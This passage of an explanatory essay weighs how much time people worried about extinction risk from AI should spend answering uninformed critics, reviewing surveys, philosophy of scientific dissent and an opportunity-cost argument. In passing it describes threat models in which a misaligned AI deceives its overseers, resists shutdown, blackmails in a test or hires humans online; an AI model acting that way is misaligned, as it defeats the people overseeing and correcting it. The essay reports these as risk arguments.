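# Whether to engage uninformed critics when the stakes are existential

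## The question and its terms

People who believe that a danger threatens humanity's survival have to decide how much time to give to critics who do not know the arguments for that belief. This question arises for any danger of that size, but most of the explicit argument about it has come from people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reported that some people in the industry think AI could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Suppose an AI safety researcher who thinks a catastrophe is possible within years has a free day. The researcher could spend it on a technical problem, such as how to catch a model that hides what it is doing, or on forty objections from emails, comment threads and newspaper columns, all of which somebody has answered before. Answering all forty in eight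 hours would leave twelve minutes for each, enough for a paragraph and a link. The technical problem might take the whole day and yield nothing.

In this report, the community is the people and organisations who already accept the risk and work to reduce it. Direct work is work on the problem itself, such as research, engineering or drafting policy. Engagement is time spent reading, answering, teaching or debating people who do not accept the risk. The opportunity cost of an hour or a sum of money is the value of its best other use, so the opportunity cost of a day spent answering the forty objections is the value of the technical work that day could have produced. People more easily forget that a day of technical work also has an opportunity cost, which is whatever the forty answers would have achieved. They might have achieved nothing, or they might have persuaded one person who controls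 a budget.

### Existential stakes

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons, however horrible, falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover from it. People usually learn to manage hazards by trial and error, but that doesn't work for existential risks because humanity could not recover from the first failure.

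Bostrom also tied the term "existential risk" to what people know when they have to decide. Some builders of the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom counts the detonation as an existential risk because nobody could rule out the disaster at the time. So even if a critic turns out to be right that a danger was never real, the people who spent time on it may still have decided well.

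The argument about AI starts from the fact that developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, so a system can end up with a goal they did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might deceive its overseers or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal, and people might then permanently lose control of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system.

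Specialists disagree about how likely any of this is, so a person who rejects the extinction claim will find many specialists on either side. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others do not, because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave about a 5% chance to extinction or something like it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models.

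### Five kinds of people

An uninformed critic rejects the community's claim without knowing the main arguments or evidence for it. The term describes only what the critic knows, so an uninformed critic may be right. Someone who has never read about AI risk can still identify a real weakness in the community's case.

An informed dissenter knows the main arguments and evidence and still rejects the claim, or some large part of it. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan took such a position in 2023, after a group of scientists and executives had signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The three argued that most of the signatories themselves thought runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, so more urgent harms from AI deserved more weight. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the statement, quotes their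 reply in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) and agrees with it. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, later served as a senior adviser to the safety report that Bengio chaired. The three disputed the urgency of runaway AI without saying it was impossible, so explaining to them what misalignment means would not have addressed their objection. Such a disagreement needs a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main claim. The date of that scientific advance is an obvious candidate here.

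An insincere critic objects for money, politics or attention and would not be moved by a good answer. Profiting from an objection is not enough to make a critic insincere, because a company director can profit from dismissing the risk and also believe the dismissal. People who warn of extinction are accused of insincerity too. The writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, anticipated that suspicion when he resigned in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that people who build AI sincerely fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the fear was not a marketing stunt.

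A newcomer, who knows little about the risk and has not taken a side, is not a critic. The question "why not just switch it off?" can come from a newcomer who wants to know or from an uninformed critic who thinks it settles the matter. An onlooker is not a critic either, but watches an exchange between the community and a critic, and may learn more from it than the critic does.

Any of the five may also be someone with power over the outcome, such as a minister, a head of research, or a voter in a close election. The thread *on being sort of back and sort of new here*, on the internet forum LessWrong, includes the claim that many people in relevant positions of power lack a basic idea of what science is and does, and that it would be "incredibly unbecoming" of those concerned about AI to decide that such people are not worth their time. People can hold power without having read about the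 subject, so a community that looks only at knowledge may leave out the people whose decisions it needs to change.

### One author, both answers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, belongs to the community and has surveyed its critics twice. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists 35 objections in six groups and answers most of them in a few sentences each. Before that, Yampolskiy classifies the people who raise them. "Non-experts" are commentators with no training in AI safety. He compares them to business executives or lawyers with opinions on cancer, whom everyone feels free to ignore. "Wrong experts" are accomplished AI researchers who do not work on safety. He points out that an expert on cement need not know where to put the emergency exits, though both subjects concern buildings. He has further categories for professional sceptics, people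 who do not know the literature, those who attack a strawman, and those with a conflict of interest or a bias.

The first two categories sort people by their credentials, which are a rough guide to what they have read. Surveys can measure how much AI researchers know of the safety literature. Yampolskiy also applies the test unevenly. When critics complain that many safety researchers do not write code, he replies that people can understand the danger without writing code, just as they can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory. That reply is fair, and a non-expert critic could use the same argument.

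Yampolskiy writes that a number of arguments are "so weak they are not worth describing", and he prints only their names, such as the arguments from Emus and from My Roommate. They come from a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. Luckily, he adds, others have taken the time to address them. Matthew Graves had written a response to the talk in January 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Yampolskiy also quotes several remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had collected and refuted, for example that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He thinks the remarks are too weak to need Russell's refutations. He leaves another two dozen or so objections for future work, since their number keeps growing and no survey could include them all.

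A few paragraphs later, the same author calls education the only solution to what he terms AI risk denialism. "A capable AI researcher not concerned with safety is very dangerous", he writes. But by his own account, the remarks he thought too poor to refute came from AI researchers, so the people he most wants to educate are the ones whose arguments he does not want to answer. He might reply that education means writing one good book, while refutation means answering each bad argument as it appears, but this works only if those researchers read the book.

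Yampolskiy is confident in education because he also believes that an intelligent person who studies the best literature will find it difficult to remain unconvinced. This allows for almost no informed dissenters. He does acknowledge that healthy scepticism has helped the field by deflating early predictions that machines would soon match humans, and he discloses that, as a safety researcher, he stands to gain if the field flourishes.

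The second survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), at first gives dissent a little more room by separating denial from scepticism. A denialist dismisses the idea that AI poses dangers, or maintains that the benefits far outweigh them. A sceptic accepts that AI could do harm, questions how much, and wants more research. The distinction depends on what a person concludes rather than how much they know, so someone who has read the whole literature and judges the benefits to be far larger counts as a denialist, while someone who has read nothing but feels vaguely uneasy counts as a sceptic. By the end of the paper the distinction has faded, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy urge their readers to call out instances of scepticism and address them "head-on".

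Yet they complain that specialists who stray outside their field can mislead bystanders and waste the time of experts, who have to repeat the same refutations. They also relay an argument from Philip Trammell that gives reason to doubt agreement among well-informed people. If people hear the deeper arguments for a claim only after accepting the introductory ones, those who find the introduction weak stop reading, and the people who know the whole case are mostly believers. Almost everyone who knows the answer to a given doubt will then think the doubt mistaken, whether or not it is. Informed dissenters would be scarce partly because the people who were unconvinced early on didn't read further.

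Both surveys are one side's account of the other. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say they classify objections by the type of mistaken thinking, and they call the critics' reasoning an "illusion" in two section headings, before discussing it. The surveys are good evidence of how part of the community regards its critics, but much weaker evidence of what the critics know.

### Forms of engagement

A great deal of the difficulty in Yampolskiy's position comes from treating engagement as one activity. It has several forms, and their costs differ by orders of magnitude. From cheap to costly, the main ones are:

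- A standing answer page, which the community writes once and then keeps up to date. The bibliography in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy includes one by Kaj Sotala from 2007, with answers to fourteen objections, and a list of myths about AI risk that Stuart Armstrong posted in 2015. The survey FAQ from AI Impacts is another: it tells every reader at once that all who completed the survey had faced questions about outcomes like extinction.
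- A reply to one critic. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat. Six weeks later Allan Dafoe and Russell answered in the same magazine. The next critic may need another reply, and the second costs nearly as much as the first.
- A course, which takes a group through the arguments over days or weeks and ties up teachers as well as writers. It suits newcomers, who have come to learn, better than critics, who mostly have not.
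- A public debate. Preparation takes time, and the critic gains a platform, but an audience of onlookers hears both sides.
- Months of joint work, in which members of the community and dissenters look for their cruxes together and try to agree on what evidence would settle them.

The researcher facing forty objections may not need to write a new answer to each. If an existing page covers thirty of them, the researcher can reply to those with a link and still have most of the day free. But the page doesn't help a critic who never opens it, and it goes out of date, as answers written in 2007 could not address systems that didn't exist yet.

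There are also different ways of withholding engagement. Deprioritising a critic means putting other work first, so the answer comes late, is short, or is just a link. Ignoring a critic means leaving the objection unread as well as unanswered, which loses any chance of learning from it. Refusing to debate rules out one form of engagement but still allows a long written reply. Suppressing a critic means acting to stop other people from hearing the objection. That is a separate subject, because it interferes with the critic's use of time rather than the community's. People do not always keep to this boundary. Yampolskiy reports a list of measures that the risk researcher Seth Baum proposed in 2018 against misinformation about superintelligence, and suggests applying it to scepticism. The list includes educating prominent voices, but also reputational costs and legal requirements. A community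 can decline to answer critics without supporting either of the last two.

### Three policies

A community that doesn't want its members to decide case by case whether to answer a critic can adopt one of three rules. The first is to answer everyone, because nobody knows in advance which critic has found a real flaw or will later run a government ministry. The second is to answer almost no one, state the community's case once in public, and spend the remaining time on direct work. The third is to sort critics and answer some of them, which saves time only if the sorting is quick and reasonably accurate.

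The third policy also needs a rule for sorting. In 2021 Yampolskiy sorted by the quality of the objection, and under that rule a minister who repeats the argument about calculators gets no answer.

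## How to tell an uninformed critic from an informed one

A community that answers some critics and ignores others needs a way to find out what each critic knows. Its members will be testing people who disagree with them, and they can easily apply the test unfairly without noticing. *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why making advanced AI safe is "lethally difficult", says that readers need a different introduction if they don't know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are. Orthogonality is the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both fail if switched off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. This part of the condition tests knowledge, but the condition also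 covers readers who don't see for themselves "why they're true". Someone who has studied instrumental convergence for years and thinks it false therefore gets the same advice as someone who has never heard of it.

Philosophers of science have studied the related question of when scientists may stop listening to people who reject a consensus. Their usual cases are tobacco, climate change, AIDS and vaccines. Specialists on AI risk have reached no such consensus, so a test that works for tobacco may not work for AI risk.

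### Tests for dissent that deserves a hearing

The philosopher Helen Longino described an ideal scientific community as having four features: public venues for criticism, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and a tempered equality of intellectual authority. Other philosophers have turned two of these into conditions on dissenters, who must respond to criticism of their own views and share some standards for judging theories with the people they disagree with. Scientists have no obligation to hear out dissenters who do neither.

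Michael Behe is a hard case for the uptake condition. Behe, a biochemist who argues that some parts of living things are too complex to have evolved, published replies to critics in *Philosophy of Science* in 2000 and *Biology & Philosophy* in 2001, then defended the same position in a 2007 book. He meets the condition if it requires only a reply. If it also requires dissenters to concede good criticisms, somebody has to decide whether the criticisms were good, and Behe and other biologists disagree about that.

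The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, agrees with earlier critics that uptake works especially badly when someone manufactures doubt. A company with enough money can answer every criticism with another study, and it is unclear who could rule that its concerns are not genuine or that the discussion is over. Miller reports a defence by Kirstin Borgerson, who argues that interested parties would gain less by manufacturing doubt if people separated the certainty needed for action from that needed for knowledge. This separation would help with existential risks, since a government may reasonably act on a 5% chance of extinction while the scientific question stays open.

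The condition about shared standards is hard to apply when the critic objects to the standards themselves. Miller describes an industry researcher who in 2001 fed ladybirds maize genetically modified to contain a toxin against root worms. After eight days almost all of the ladybirds had died. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds. A critic who insisted on longer trials would be right to reject the researcher's standard. If sharing "some" standards means only that both sides care about evidence, nearly everyone meets the condition, but if it means accepting the methods in use, this critic does not.

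Kristina Rolin, another philosopher, thinks Longino's uptake condition should be supplemented with a fair distribution of epistemic responsibility. Critics would bear a fair share of the burden of proof instead of leaving all the work of justification to the people they challenge. An episode in climate science, in which a critic demanded much more work than he did himself, shows why someone might want such a rule. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the "hockey stick" graph, which showed a sharp rise in northern temperatures in the twentieth century. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes how Congressman Joe Barton wrote to Mann in June 2005, citing a newspaper article about alleged errors in the work. Barton demanded lists of funding sources, computer code, the locations of data archives and a history of Mann's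 research. Mann had to get legal advice and called the response "a major time sink".

Rolin's rule deals easily with Barton, but it is harder to apply where people dispute who should bear the burden of proof. Miller points out that the usual statistical standard for testing a chemical is to assume it is safe until someone proves harm, and that in some settings people might reasonably assume the opposite. People disagree in the same way about AI. Those who fear extinction think that anyone building a machine more capable than humans should have to show it is safe, while many who doubt the danger think that anyone predicting an unprecedented disaster should have to show it is likely.

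Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to identify harmful dissent directly. They began with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the fourth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Biddle and Leuschner think motive is a poor test of harmful dissent, though it is the obvious ground for complaint in this case. Scientists normally hope for a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can help a field by spreading its researchers over more approaches. Research that nobody does for the sake of truth would be a problem, but some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely prove what drives a scientist. A community that wants to ignore insincere critics has the same difficulty proving motive.

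Instead they proposed four conditions. As Miller restates them, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if all of these hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
- The research avoids risks to industry at the price of greater risks to the public.
- The risks to industry and the risks to the public fall largely on different parties.

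The tobacco industry's long campaign to cast doubt on whether smoking causes lung cancer fits all four. Smokers died, the research was poor, the companies profited, and the public suffered most of the harm.

Biddle and Leuschner's conditions do not settle whether an AI executive who dismisses the risk of extinction is doing harm. Any claim about extinction, however weak, meets the condition about severe consequences, so that condition cannot separate good warnings from bad ones. The condition about risks to industry may well fit the executive. But it is hard to say what conventions the executive has violated, because the field has no settled ones for evidence about systems that do not exist yet. The risks also do not fall neatly on different parties, because extinction would kill the executive too. Biddle and Leuschner offer their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a dissenter who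 does not meet them all may still be doing harm.

The hockey stick graph also shows that dissent can be harmful without being uninformed. Neither Stephen McIntyre nor Ross McKitrick is a climate scientist, but they knew a great deal about the graph and published two papers against it. According to Biddle and Leuschner, the 2003 paper relied on an incorrect version of the data, and the 2005 paper discarded as noise a pattern that showed the warming. If Biddle and Leuschner are right, the fault was in the quality of the work, and asking McIntyre and McKitrick what they had read would not have revealed it.

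### Objections to the tests, and two replies

Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argued in 2014 that neither uptake nor shared standards identifies the dissent that scientists may ignore. In their 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*, they wrote that a successful test would have to identify bad dissent reliably and leave legitimate dissent alone, because people want the test in order to act on it.

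They argue that Biddle and Leuschner's conditions do not achieve this, and Miller reports two of their reasons. The first is that the conditions about industry miss some of the clearest cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt the safety of childhood vaccines, work against the financial interests of drug companies. Even climate denial, which helps one industry, hurts companies that sell alternative energy. Miller replies that the conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so missing some cases makes them less useful but does not refute them. The second reason is that dissenters and defenders of a consensus often disagree about whether anyone has broken a conventional standard, because one group sees a signal where the other sees noise. A judge who already sides with the consensus will therefore conclude that the dissenters broke one.

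*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a later article, builds on Biddle and Leuschner's work but attributes the harm mainly to skewed science and effective public dissemination. It treats outside agendas and severe consequences as factors that can contribute. If that is right, a community should consider how widely an objection spreads as well as how bad it is.

Miller thinks the idea behind Biddle and Leuschner's account is sound and replaces their conditions with three others. Dissent is inappropriate if it fails any one of them:

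- A politically legitimate process has produced the dissenting view and, where the view has become a basis for public action, has adopted it.
- If accepting the view turned out to be a mistake, the harms and benefits would fall fairly on different groups in society.
- The dissenters ask for an amount of evidence that allows meaningful claims, and that does not knowingly rule out some result in advance.

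Miller illustrates the last condition with statistical significance. Researchers usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. They could have settled on 6% or 4.6%, but 45% would be useless. The condition is useful in the argument about AI because either side can fail it. A critic who will accept only an actual AI takeover as evidence cannot be convinced in time, and a believer also fails if no amount of good behaviour by AI systems would count against the danger.

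The fairness condition needs a further step when the sides disagree about what causes the harm. Some people who deny that HIV causes AIDS hold that the drugs cause the symptoms, so each side accuses the other of endangering patients. Miller would side with whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. Agreement probably rests on knowledge if the people who agree mean the same things by their terms, draw on evidence from several methods, and differ in sex, politics and employer. The medical consensus on HIV meets these conditions. Miller thinks the personal investment of a few scientists and their political support explain the dissent better than knowledge does.

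This procedure gives the community little help with AI. There is no general consensus to explain, and agreement among safety researchers alone does not satisfy the diversity condition well, since people choose that work partly because they already accept the risk. Philip Trammell argues that people who find the introductory case weak stop reading, which is a reason to require diversity. Miller also leaves it to public debate to decide which political processes are legitimate and which distributions of risk are fair. If the community decided these questions by itself, it would again be judging its own case.

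An obvious objection to Miller's test is that it would have excluded Copernicus. Miller answers that Copernicus guessed correctly about the sun but didn't know it, because he could not explain why the earth seems to stand still or why the stars do not appear to shift as it moves. The consensus against him did not rest on knowledge either, since the Church blocked the alternatives. This answer may settle what people knew at the time, but it is less useful for deciding whom to read, because Copernicus's correct guess would have been well worth an astronomer's time despite its gaps.

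Nash (2018), in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies to another article by de Melo-Martín and Intemann, which called targeting seemingly problematic dissent misguided and dangerous. Nash argues that leaving such dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous, that relying heavily on education has its own risks, and that targeting is sometimes the best option. Because Nash argues for judging by context, the article gives no rule that a community could apply mechanically. But it weakens the argument that nobody should sort critics because every test makes mistakes. People with limited time sort critics whether they mean to or not, even if only by answering whoever wrote last. A community also needs less certainty to put a critic's email at the bottom of the pile than to attack the critic publicly.

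### What AI experts have heard of

You can ask people directly which ideas they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, the method behind current AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. People already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, in which case the survey overstates how much experts know about it.

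Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it, starting with the least known.

| Term | Area | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
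| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The 63% for instrumental convergence is the most striking number because that idea is central to the case for extinction risk.

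Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with differences in familiarity associated with roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field found a larger gap on whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. However, only 23% of respondents knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people.

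Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. The correlations fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if scepticism keeps people from reading the research. Someone who sees the extinction claim in a headline and finds it silly has no reason to look up instrumental convergence, while someone who finds it alarming may spend a year studying it. The survey would then show the same pattern even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. Field's figures also pool other respondents with safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk as part of their job.

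An experiment inside the survey could in principle separate the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: an excerpt from Stuart Russell summarising fears about alignment, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction and served as a baseline. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *WIRED* article produced similar responses. Field thinks this may reflect settled worldviews. It may also reflect the small scale of the test, since only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and no excerpt took more than five minutes to read. The result gives no support to the idea that ignorance kept these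 experts from being more concerned, though it does not show that knowledge makes no difference.

A respondent can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much the same idea. Other respondents raised objections that do not depend on the term. One complained that Aschenbrenner's scenario extrapolated naively from a graph.

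The safety researchers, for their part, knew slightly less than the others about machine learning terms, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. This finding probably rests on only seven safety researchers, since every average that Field prints for their opinions is a whole number of sevenths. If it holds up, each side can call the other uninformed. The safety community can say that most machine learning academics barely know instrumental convergence, and the academics can say that people who predict what trained systems will do should know more about training. Either group could apply Yampolskiy's label of "wrong experts" to the other, just as health officials early in the Covid-19 pandemic could have applied it to aerosol scientists.

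### Sceptics who had studied the case

Ignorance may not explain most doubt about AI risk. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 skeptics in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. They either did not think that general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse, or thought that the movement overrates AI safety. Before the interviews, 40% had spent 100 hours or more reading, thinking or talking about the subject, 50% had spent 10 to 50 hours, and 10% had spent less than 10 hours. Almost half used AI or machine learning in their jobs.

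Trötzmüller recruited interviewees by inviting people who thought the concern was overblown, so the interviews can't show how common such people are. But they show that some people remain unconvinced after a hundred hours in a movement that tends to disagree with them. This is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's belief that an intelligent person who reads the best literature will struggle to remain a sceptic.

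Trötzmüller found that some sceptics reasoned quite well, while others relied on objections that had already been convincingly refuted in texts they had never come across. One interviewee argued that the success of statistical learning is poor evidence that general intelligence is near, because something else is missing and nobody knows what. Another compared the world to the weather and doubted that any intelligence, however great, could steer a system so unpredictable. A third, who worked in medicine, said that a computer would never produce a reasonable forecast of its own on a complex question, and events have since refuted that.

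It can be hard to tell whether an objection already has an answer. One interviewee said that an AI without a body could not do much in the physical world. Trötzmüller gave the standard reply, that it could hire people over the internet. The interviewee answered that others would find out, and that the AI would have to persuade its helpers to risk their lives. A member of the community who had stopped listening after the first sentence would have assumed the objection was already answered and missed this rejoinder, which deserved its own reply.

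Trötzmüller started out believing the risk was substantial, found only a few of the arguments convincing, and did not meaningfully change position. Even so, Trötzmüller concluded from the interviews that there was demand for better communication of the case. The sceptics who had missed a published answer needed someone to send them a link to it.

### The complaint that there is no text to answer

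A critic can be uninformed only about a particular body of argument, and critics of the case for AI risk say that nobody will tell them which one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that works towards automating jobs with AI, and they report hearing that their work will destroy the world. They write that they want to answer, but that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", so they chose the closest thing they could find, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

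Barnett and his co-founders found the book hard to reply to. The chapter with the main argument spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an invented AI company, and in their view it offers effectively no research on real systems. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, not for the writers to produce the superintelligence itself. They also examined the book's online appendix, which lists cases of bad behaviour by AI systems, such as blackmail in a test, as signs of "alien drives". They reply that blackmail is a very human thing to do. Even if that answer is wrong, they are not uninformed critics, because they have read the appendix.

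Barnett (2023) posted *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* in December 2023, asking effective altruists for the best article, or set of articles, making a comprehensive case for a more than 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. He listed twelve points on which he thought he disagreed with most effective altruists, and seven on which he disagreed with other critics. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that no such article seemed to him both up to date and reasonable. He suggested three partial ones and thought somebody might write a comprehensive case within the next few years.

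Replies to the 2025 essay are split over whether critics should look beyond the book for the best version of its argument. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader who was largely convinced by the case for doom thought the book argued it weakly, and said that critics can read several texts and answer the best version, as academics do. Barnett's own history gives this view some support. In 2023 he decided to answer two texts by researchers closer to the mainstream, and preferred to leave *AGI Ruin* aside because critics had already said a good deal about that school of thought, but the 2025 essay returned to it. Another reader defended the essay's choice, saying that the book was supposed to be the most careful and current version of its writers' argument, and that a critic who improves it too much ends up refuting a position its writers would reject.

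Others say that the case is easy enough to find. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replied line by line and condensed the book, chapter by chapter, into a few sentences. In that summary, training gives an AI goals that match, at best, what the training happened to reward, those goals will not coincide with human flourishing, and the AI will win a conflict. This answers the complaint that the premises are unclear. In response to the separate complaint about evidence, S.K. offers examples such as one chatbot's fixation on spirals, which nobody trained it to have.

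Both sides of this exchange would claim to meet Longino's conditions. The founders of Mechanize accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of insisting, whatever the evidence, that their theories allowed for it all along, which amounts to accusing them of failing at uptake. A reader on the forum answered that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. The two sides disagree about what should count as evidence, and more reading by either would not settle that.

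Better texts would help, since neither side has a single text that sets out its case. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) presents the basic case as numbered premises, beginning with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, and then lists the gaps in it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* pairs each argument with selected counterarguments and the names of people who have discussed it favourably. The case is therefore available to anyone who looks, but a critic who refutes one argument still has nine to go, which is why Barnett and his co-founders complain. For the sceptics' side, *Against Doom and Pause AI* reviews who has written what.

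A member of the community can send a critic the premises from an outline like Grace's and ask which one is false, and why. A critic who has never seen them can read them in a few minutes and still give a useful answer. An informed critic will name a premise at once, and may ask what evidence would lead the community to give it up.

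## The argument from opportunity cost

Answering a critic can take days, though finding out what the critic knows may take only a few minutes. In the 2013 LessWrong thread *Outside views and MIRI's FAI endgame*, Wei Dai criticised the plans of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for building a safe AI, and wondered why people at MIRI so often left such criticisms unanswered. Someone replying from MIRI's side said that answering criticism "takes enormous amounts of time", and gave the example of *Superintelligence*, a book that Nick Bostrom was then finishing. It covered perhaps a tenth of what insiders considered the basics of AI risk, and would take Bostrom about two and a half years and other people hundreds of hours.

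Dai thought lack of time was a fair excuse for dismissing people who knew little about the subject. But Dai's own posts shared most of MIRI's assumptions and disputed only one or two points at a time. The person from MIRI's side then asked which threads most needed an answer and posted first replies to two of them. Another participant thought Dai had found a real problem but had kept quiet because discussing it would not help until MIRI had tried several strategies. Lack of time was therefore only part of the explanation, and it was a much weaker reason for not answering an informed dissenter like Dai than for not answering an uninformed critic.

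Written out in full, the argument for giving uninformed critics little time has five premises:

- The loss would be total and final.
- Time is short.
- Few people are able to do the direct work.
- An hour spent on weak objections reduces the risk less than an hour of direct work does.
- The people who would answer the critics are the same people who would otherwise do the direct work.

If all five premises are true, each hour spent on weak objections leaves humanity in slightly more danger than it needed to be. The last two alone are enough for that conclusion. People usually offer the other three as reasons to believe that direct work is the better use of an hour, but they are weaker reasons than they look.

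### The size of the loss

Let V be the value of everything that extinction would destroy. Suppose an hour of direct work lowers the chance of extinction by a, and an hour of engagement lowers it by b. The hours are then worth aV and bV, so direct work is better whenever a is larger than b, regardless of the size of V. If direct work lowers the risk by one in a billion per hour and engagement by two in a billion, engagement is twice as good whether V is eight billion lives or eight trillion.

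High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to prefer research over answering critics. A colleague could reply that too much is at stake to leave a hostile minister unpersuaded, and they would still have to estimate a and b to settle the disagreement.

The value at stake, V, matters when people compare work on the risk with something else. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight lives on average, which is a strong reason to spend an hour on AI risk instead of watching television. A large V also makes the benefits of engagement that are unrelated to the risk, such as being polite to a stranger, very small by comparison.

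Even there, a higher estimate of the danger does not always strengthen the case for working on it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extends a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every century, it will last 100 centuries on average, but if the chance is 50%, it will last only two, so preventing extinction today saves a much shorter future. This lowers V, so direct work and engagement lose value together and the choice between them stays the same.

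The finality of the loss matters more than its size, because it creates a deadline. An hour of work against extinction counts only if its benefit arrives in time, whereas a road safety campaign that succeeds a year late still saves lives from then on. People also gain more from finding their own errors beforehand, because there is no second attempt.

### How short the time is

Ord (2014) concluded in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project, that the best time to persuade people is probably earlier than the best time to do research. The main reason he gave for delaying work, which he called nearsightedness, is that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later find that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

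He set four considerations against this. Changing course helps more if it happens early, before a movement has trained hundreds of specialists in the wrong subject. Skills and influence are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Some research has many stages that must follow one another, so it has to start early. And early work can produce more workers. Ord thought that an extra hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours of labour later. He also thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

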